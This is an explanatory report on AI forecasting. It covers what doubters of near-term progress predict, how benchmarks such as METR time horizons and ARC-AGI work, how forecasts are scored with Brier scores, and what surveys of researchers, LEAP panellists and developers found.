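# Why technical communities doubt near-term AI progress, and how to revise forecasts after surprises

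## What is being doubted, and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, how widely people will use them, or what will change as a result. Most such forecasts now concern large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous collections of text to produce more of it. By 2026 these models also write software, solve mathematical problems and operate computers through long chains of steps. Many people with technical training expected them to improve more slowly than they did, while others expected them to remake office work and the wider economy sooner than has happened. Judging either group requires knowing what each person was predicting, which the phrase "AI progress" is too broad to specify.

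### Four claims under one name

Some people who doubt AI progress doubt that models will keep scoring higher on tests. Others doubt that anyone can rely on a model to do a job in an actual workplace. Still others accept both but don't expect the economy to change soon. And some doubt only that we are near artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

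Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research institute RAND, draw similar lines. They separate the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its arrival in widely used products, and both of these from the onset of measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist. Economists mostly forecast the effects. So a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both turn out to be right. The delay between invention and effect can be long: in American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity trailed its first adoption by two to four decades. It need not be, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. (Language models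 drafted most of the RAND text and the researchers then checked it, so it serves better as a map of the debate than as evidence in it.)

People hold these doubts in different combinations. In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam accepts that the well-known curves of rising test performance may be "narrowly correct" but denies that they describe real work. Using figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating from test scores gives tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

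*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, takes seriously the finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours. The essay doubts the next step, that such a record will by itself persuade large American companies to hand the work over.

The other two pairings come from positions that Sarma and colleagues sketch. A forecaster can expect models to improve only modestly but the economy to change a lot, because firms might adopt those improvements very quickly. A forecaster can also expect test scores to keep rising as companies use more computing power, yet think that AGI needs new ideas about how to build the systems and so would arrive in the mid-2030s or the 2040s.

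A new record on a mathematics test should count against anyone who predicted that scores would stall, but not against an economist who predicted flat productivity.

### Who the doubters are, and what they can see

The technical communities in question are machine-learning researchers, software developers, mathematicians and forecasters. Each has a good view of something.

Machine-learning researchers design and train the models, so they know best how they work, but how much they can see of current progress depends heavily on where they work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most research happens inside the leading laboratories, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how fast things are moving (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Staff at these laboratories also work with models that nobody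 else can try. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That number rests on informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Still, university researchers who have only the public models see different evidence from laboratory staff, so some disagreement between the two groups is to be expected.

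Software developers see AI tools at work every day, often in large bodies of code they know well, so they are well placed to notice unreliability. They cannot easily see what an unreleased model can do or how AI performs in a law office. Mathematicians can test AI unusually clearly because a proof either holds or fails, and they can tell a deep problem from one that is merely unfamiliar. But they too have worked with partial information. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues recount that the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

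Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They have practice in turning evidence into probabilities and in finding out afterwards that they were wrong. AI researchers usually lack this practice but have the subject knowledge that superforecasters usually lack. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more in forecasting AGI.

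### Benchmarks, time horizons and the ECI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, followed a typical pattern. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. After that, many leading models scored in the high 80s, and the test was barely useful for distinguishing between them, which researchers call saturation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, says benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

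A model's score also depends on how it is tested. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, treats each result as the joint product of the model, the version of the test, the prompting method, the computing budget for each answer, the judge and the date. A different budget or judge can change the same model's score. The training data may also have included the test questions, which would inflate the score. How well benchmark scores predict performance at work is a separate, contested question.

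METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, built a measure that is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

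With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's horizons for that model on an older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Odds of 4 to 1 at 27 minutes make k about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On that curve the model would complete a one-hour task about 71% of the time and an eight-hour task about 43% of the time. Any forecast about horizons has to state the success rate, because "five hours" and "half an hour" can both be correct for the same model.

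The horizon measures task difficulty. It does not describe how long a model can run unattended, and a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do everything a person does in a working day. METR likens its human baseline to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking.

Within those limits, the growth has been steep. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last figure is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could establish an upper limit. Since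 May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Revising the tasks can also make old and new results hard to compare. METR changed its suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models, and METR (2026) reported that the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. But Costa compared seven models on both versions and found that a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. With only seven models, this is a rough estimate, but it is reason enough not to join old and new points into one trend line.

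The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid saturation altogether. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI jointly estimates a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark, and a slope for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. A model's expected score depends on the gap C − D and is 50% when the two are equal. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

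The method does not use release dates, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports a roughly linear rise over time. That trend is useful to forecasters, but a straight line on the index does not establish that ability grows by equal amounts each year. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of "smarter" as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI also reports an acceleration beginning in 2024, but adds that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

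These measures also depend on few sources. In Costa's sample of 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, 52 came from METR's current suite, so a flaw in that suite would affect all 52.

In late 2026, three companies were close together at the top of the field. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, another composite of many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Costs were also falling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a gain of 5.2 points over the company's September flagship on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

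### Scoring a forecast

The claim "AI will probably do this soon" is almost impossible to prove wrong. A probability forecast avoids this problem by assigning a number to an event that will either happen or not happen by a stated date. A forecast of when an event will happen can be given as a median and an 80% interval. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have occurred. The interval runs from the year by which they think there is a 10% chance it has occurred to the year by which they think there is a 90% chance. Two forecasters with a median of 2040 hold very different views if one's interval runs from 2030 to 2055 and the other's extends past 2100.

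A group's median forecast can also hide wide disagreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. The upper quarter of experts put the chance at 81% and the lower quarter at 30%.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. But calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by quoting the long-run average every time, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

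The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 10%, another gives it 25%, and it happens:

- (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625, or about 0.56

Both forecasters thought the event unlikely and scored poorly when it happened, but the more confident doubter scored worse. If the event had not happened, the 10% forecaster would have done slightly better, scoring 0.01 against about 0.06. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

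Because the error is squared, a forecaster's best strategy is to state the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can affect only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. The 25% forecast was therefore better only if the true probability was above 17.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and a single outcome cannot show whether it was.

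A run of outcomes can tell us much more about a forecaster's accuracy than a single outcome can. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 10% chance and six of them happen, the average score is (6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Saying 30% each time would have scored 0.21. But questions about AI are seldom independent. One strong model can settle several in the same week, so twenty such questions may carry only as much information as five independent ones.

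### Why nobody can yet score an AGI date

This scoring requires an outcome, and AGI forecasts do not have one that people accept. Events in 2026 cannot refute a median forecast of 2047. Parts of a forecast can be scored earlier. By most definitions, AGI had not arrived by 2025, so anyone who gave that a 60% chance receives a penalty of 0.36 on that question. But in most AGI forecasts, most of the probability is on future years.

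Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because definitions of it differ. OpenAI defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues grade models across ten areas of human cognition, and scored GPT-4 at 27% of AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasting platforms have to write criteria that someone can check, which narrows what is being forecast and, as Sarma and colleagues argue, probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

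The arrival of AGI may not settle the argument either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that this could be the beginning of the AGI era, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian article that relays reporting from The Guardian. A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2035 could reasonably refuse to concede the argument.

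A 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most of those predictions were informal and had vague targets, so they are better evidence of how people used to talk about AI than of how well a careful forecaster could do.

That leaves nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a given score by December or what METR will measure next year. Someone can be well calibrated on these over twelve months and still be badly wrong about AGI over twenty years. But short-term accuracy is the only kind anyone can observe at present, and checking it can expose errors quickly. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR published predictions for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. About a month later, the forecaster wrote that the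 ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

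## What surveys of researchers and developers say

Most AI researchers surveyed doubt that present methods are enough to reach AGI, but far fewer doubt that AI will have large effects by 2040. Their expected dates for human-level AI range from the 2040s to the end of the century, depending heavily on the question's wording.

### Doubt about the methods

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scholarly society, published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The panel had asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. In response, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The panel received 475 responses, about two thirds from people in universities.

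The question did not include a date, so "unlikely" was not a prediction of slow progress. A researcher could think that AGI needs a new idea and also expect someone to have it next year. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Laboratories had recently begun rewarding models for correct answers, which taught them to reason at length before replying. Some respondents could have counted this as scaling and others as something new.

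A later and much smaller poll shows that some researchers hold both views. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews conducted an online poll of 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the results, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought present methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. But 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and another 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These last three groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or at most five years away.

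The difference between the AAAI's 76% and Cybernews's 52% doesn't show that researchers have become more confident in scaling, because the surveys' questions and samples differ too much. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

### Two dates for what sounds like the same event

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect advances in AI. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing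 people it had invited by mistake.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply. The instructions for both questions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so they don't have to guess whether employers would buy the machines or governments would permit them.

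An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the 2024 survey it was 56 years later. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each milestone. The dates for occupations from earlier surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round.

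| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A difference in who answered is unlikely to explain this gap. AI Impacts assigns versions of its questions at random, so the groups should hold similar views on average, and the questions themselves are the more likely cause. Before its question about occupations, AI Impacts asks about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then about a job likely to be among the last automated. A respondent who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice obstacles they would miss when asked about "every task". This is only a guess, and according to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

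The gap is much smaller for early dates. In the 2023 round, respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of occupations by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the distant future, for which respondents have the least evidence.

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the date for every task was 2042 and the date for occupations was 2098. Quoting only one of these dates can make researchers look like believers or doubters, so neither should be called the view of the field. The change over time is more informative, because AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical. In 2016, the date for every task was 2061, which was 45 years away. By the 2024 survey it was 18 years away, and the date for occupations had also moved earlier.

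The largest recent shift, from 2059 to 2047, may partly reflect a change of sample, because AI Impacts expanded its invitations between those two rounds from authors at two conferences to authors at all six venues. ChatGPT also came out between the two rounds and is the more obvious cause.

### What LEAP means by 2050

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, describes surveys meant to cover the full range of expert views. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

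The panel's AGI date comes from its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

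This is a demanding standard. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but fell short of the best tenth of psychotherapists would not meet it, and neither would one that could do everything at six times the cost of a person. Cybernews asked only for a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. By that standard more than a fifth of its respondents thought AGI had arrived. (A footnote to the institute's own article describes AGI differently again, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

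LEAP also asked panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in what year they expected this, assuming it happens. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

So 2050 is the halfway point only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast:

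- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the chance of AGI passes 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people, but it shows that the median expert is more doubtful than "AGI by 2050" suggests. The same forecast also puts the chance of AGI within thirteen years at one in five, under a definition that is hard to dispute.

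The panel is much less doubtful about nearer-term questions. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Members of the public said 2037. The experts also thought AI would probably be very important. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 it would rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, and another 35% chance that it would rank higher.

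They expected more modest changes to ordinary work. Portfolio reports that in LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The experts also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. That would be noticeably slower job growth, but far from the mass unemployment that some company leaders have predicted.

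### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In the institute's first results, announced in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. Panellists had read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. In the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student. The slow scenario also includes some household robots that can load a dishwasher.

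One complaint was that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. Panellists who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level had no option that described this, and such an ambitious minimum might have raised everyone's sense of what was normal. One of the researchers behind LEAP replied that the instructions asked for the *best* match, so the slow option also covered anything slower. The researcher added that some panellists had the opposite objection, that the slow scenario had already come true. The reply makes the answers easier to interpret, but it doesn't rule out an effect on panellists' judgement. It also shows how little they agreed about what AI could already do in 2025.

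The second complaint was more serious. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario.

Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be slow but expects a tenth of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. That forecaster answers 10% for the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress so obvious that the whole panel would choose that scenario, and a 90% chance that nobody would. This forecaster also answers 10%, because that is the average share expected. Their identical answers don't show that they disagree about whether rapid progress is possible.

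The institute changed its wording in response. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the new version and partly credits a critic who writes as titotal. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The number is the same, but it now describes an expected vote. In 2030 the institute can compare it with the panel's actual vote to test how well the experts predicted that vote, but this won't show how likely they thought rapid progress was. The later question about AGI avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

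### What developers distrust

Software developers have mostly answered questions about the tools they already use. More than 49,000 people took part in the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of those who answered the question about AI tools, 84% were using them in their work or planned to. Yet 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output, while 33% trusted it. The most common frustration, which 66% reported, was answers that were almost right.

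A developer can use a tool every day and still check everything it writes, so heavy use and low trust are compatible. Such distrust reflects how reliable the tools were in mid-2025, before the release of GPT-5, and is weak evidence of where the developer thinks AI is heading. But one question asked why developers might still turn to another person in a future where AI can do most coding tasks, and about 75% said they would do so when they didn't trust the AI's answer. That suggests many expected unreliability to last. Stack Overflow, which built its business on programmers asking each other for help, recruits respondents largely through its own site and mailing lists, so the survey probably under-represents developers who have stopped visiting because an AI tool now answers their questions. It also has no response rate, because anyone can take part and there is no fixed list of invitations.

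### Who answers, and when

The AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when they were published. By February 2026, the leading model's 50% time horizon on METR's tests was about 18 times as long as when the researchers replied. Researchers might give the same dates today, but that would be surprising, because their predicted dates moved earlier in each of the previous rounds. The survey is therefore weak evidence that researchers doubt near-term progress now, though it is good evidence of what they thought at the end of 2024.

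LEAP publishes much faster, but the information in its surveys can still go out of date. In its eighth survey, LEAP told panellists that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, but METR published a figure of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open. Small groups can react more quickly. On 10 November, six months after LEAP had closed its AGI question, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts for fully automated AI research forward to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

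Low response rates are a problem if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Suppose researchers are evenly split between those who expect human-level AI before some year and those who expect it later. If 12% of the first group and 8% of the second reply, the overall response rate is 10%, as in the AI Impacts survey, but 60% of the replies come from people who expect it before that year.

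In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the group's surveys have kept this bias small. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts pays respondents and sends many reminders. In 2023, when 15% of those invited took part, only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These precautions are sensible, but Grace is defending her own survey, and most of her checks concern answers about human extinction rather than dates. In one check that does concern dates, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI earlier, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues suggest a possible bias in the other direction, since surveys of AI researchers may over-represent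 people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

None of these surveys reaches many people at the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think their survey probably under-represents laboratory staff, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws names from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk, of whom nine worked at a frontier company. When LEAP launched, 20 of its 339 experts worked for one of five leading AI companies.

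It is not clear how much their absence distorts the results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory staff. In LEAP's first three surveys, by contrast, people from industry gave much the same forecasts as economists and academic computer scientists. The institute compared its groups of experts in pairs, question by question, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only about a quarter of the industry group worked at the five leading companies, so the surveys could easily have missed a difference confined to those companies' staff.

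## Technical arguments for expecting slower progress, and how they have fared

Surveys seldom record why people doubt near-term AI progress, but five technical arguments recur in what the doubters publish: language models generalise poorly to new problems, they lack something that general intelligence needs, they stop learning when training ends, the resources needed to improve them will run short, and institutions will adopt them slowly however good they become.

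AI developers read these arguments too. A critic explains why the current method cannot do something, developers change the method, and the next model can do it. The critic may then have been right about the old method but wrong to expect slow progress.

### Generalising to new problems

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at particular tasks is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that standard, a program trained on millions of chess games may be very good at chess without being at all intelligent.

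Chollet described the mechanism in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), written for ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded. On his account, training fills a language model with millions of small programs, or reusable ways of turning an input into an output. Given a prompt, the model retrieves one and applies it. Solving a new problem requires combining old programs into a new one, which he thought language models could not do. Training a larger model on more text would add programs but not the ability to combine them.

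If so, larger models should keep failing at simple puzzles they haven't seen before. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to check this. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows typically three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or any knowledge that a four-year-old lacks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes.

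For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public ARC tasks, so the format was not new to it. Chollet still called it a breakthrough and wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". He thought o3's chain of reasoning was a new program that the model had assembled for the problem.

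His claim about scaling has held up. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without reasoning first. But OpenAI had met his objection with a new method, so anyone who had taken the objection as a reason to expect years of failure on new problems would have been wrong.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) then narrowed the argument in *ARC Prize 2025*, arguing that reasoning models are reliable only when their training covered the subject and their answers can be checked. They wrote that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way.

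They also suspected that models had become familiar with ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, the model's reasoning included the colours that ARC tasks assign to those numbers, although the prompt contained no reference to ARC or the colours. A laboratory could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. Few of the test's private puzzles would then be unlike those the model had trained on.

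### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few buttons and sometimes click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by experimenting, then use what they have learned on harder levels.

A player's score for each completed level depends on how many actions they take:

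level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions that a typical successful human needed and a is the number that the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports one critic's complaint that the method was designed to produce low scores. Squaring lowers the score for slow play sharply, but it can't explain the first results. ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still score about 4%. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a five-level game, a model could earn that by finishing only the introductory level, using three to four times as many actions as a person.

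ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The table lists scores from all three tests. The 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

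| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (early version) | December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the ARC Prize contest | November 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 31%, or 54% with added software |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
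| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | mid-2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Both Astra scores come from the same model and the same private set of games. They differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can write notes to itself and see them on the next turn, but it loses the private reasoning behind each move. OpenAI noticed the effect in July while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The model had to work out the game again after every action, and once the record of play grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI then kept the private reasoning between turns and added what it calls compaction, in which the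 model summarises a long history instead of losing the start of it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's second set-up, the Provider Adapter, uses these two features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
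|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra's memory was intact, extra reasoning helped it little. In the Standard column, Astra oddly did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. That explanation is a guess, but it fits the idea that memory was the main obstacle.

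*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that used no training. It kept a map of the states it had visited and explored systematically from there. On a preview of ARC-AGI-3, it solved a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time. In some of the early games, careful record-keeping evidently helped as much as insight.

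Chollet has objected to harnesses in general. According to eWeek, he regards the scaffolding people build around a model as human intelligence, which the model only carries out. This is a fair description of some harnesses. One designed around a few ARC-AGI-3 games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. But the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT, and human players can also remember their recent thoughts.

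The 99.9% therefore better reflects what Astra can do as people actually use it, while the 62.7% is the right number for comparing Astra with other models on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize's researchers thought models might eventually solve the games, but wrongly expected them to need far more experimenting than people do. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This efficiency matters more than the score, because Chollet had defined intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills.

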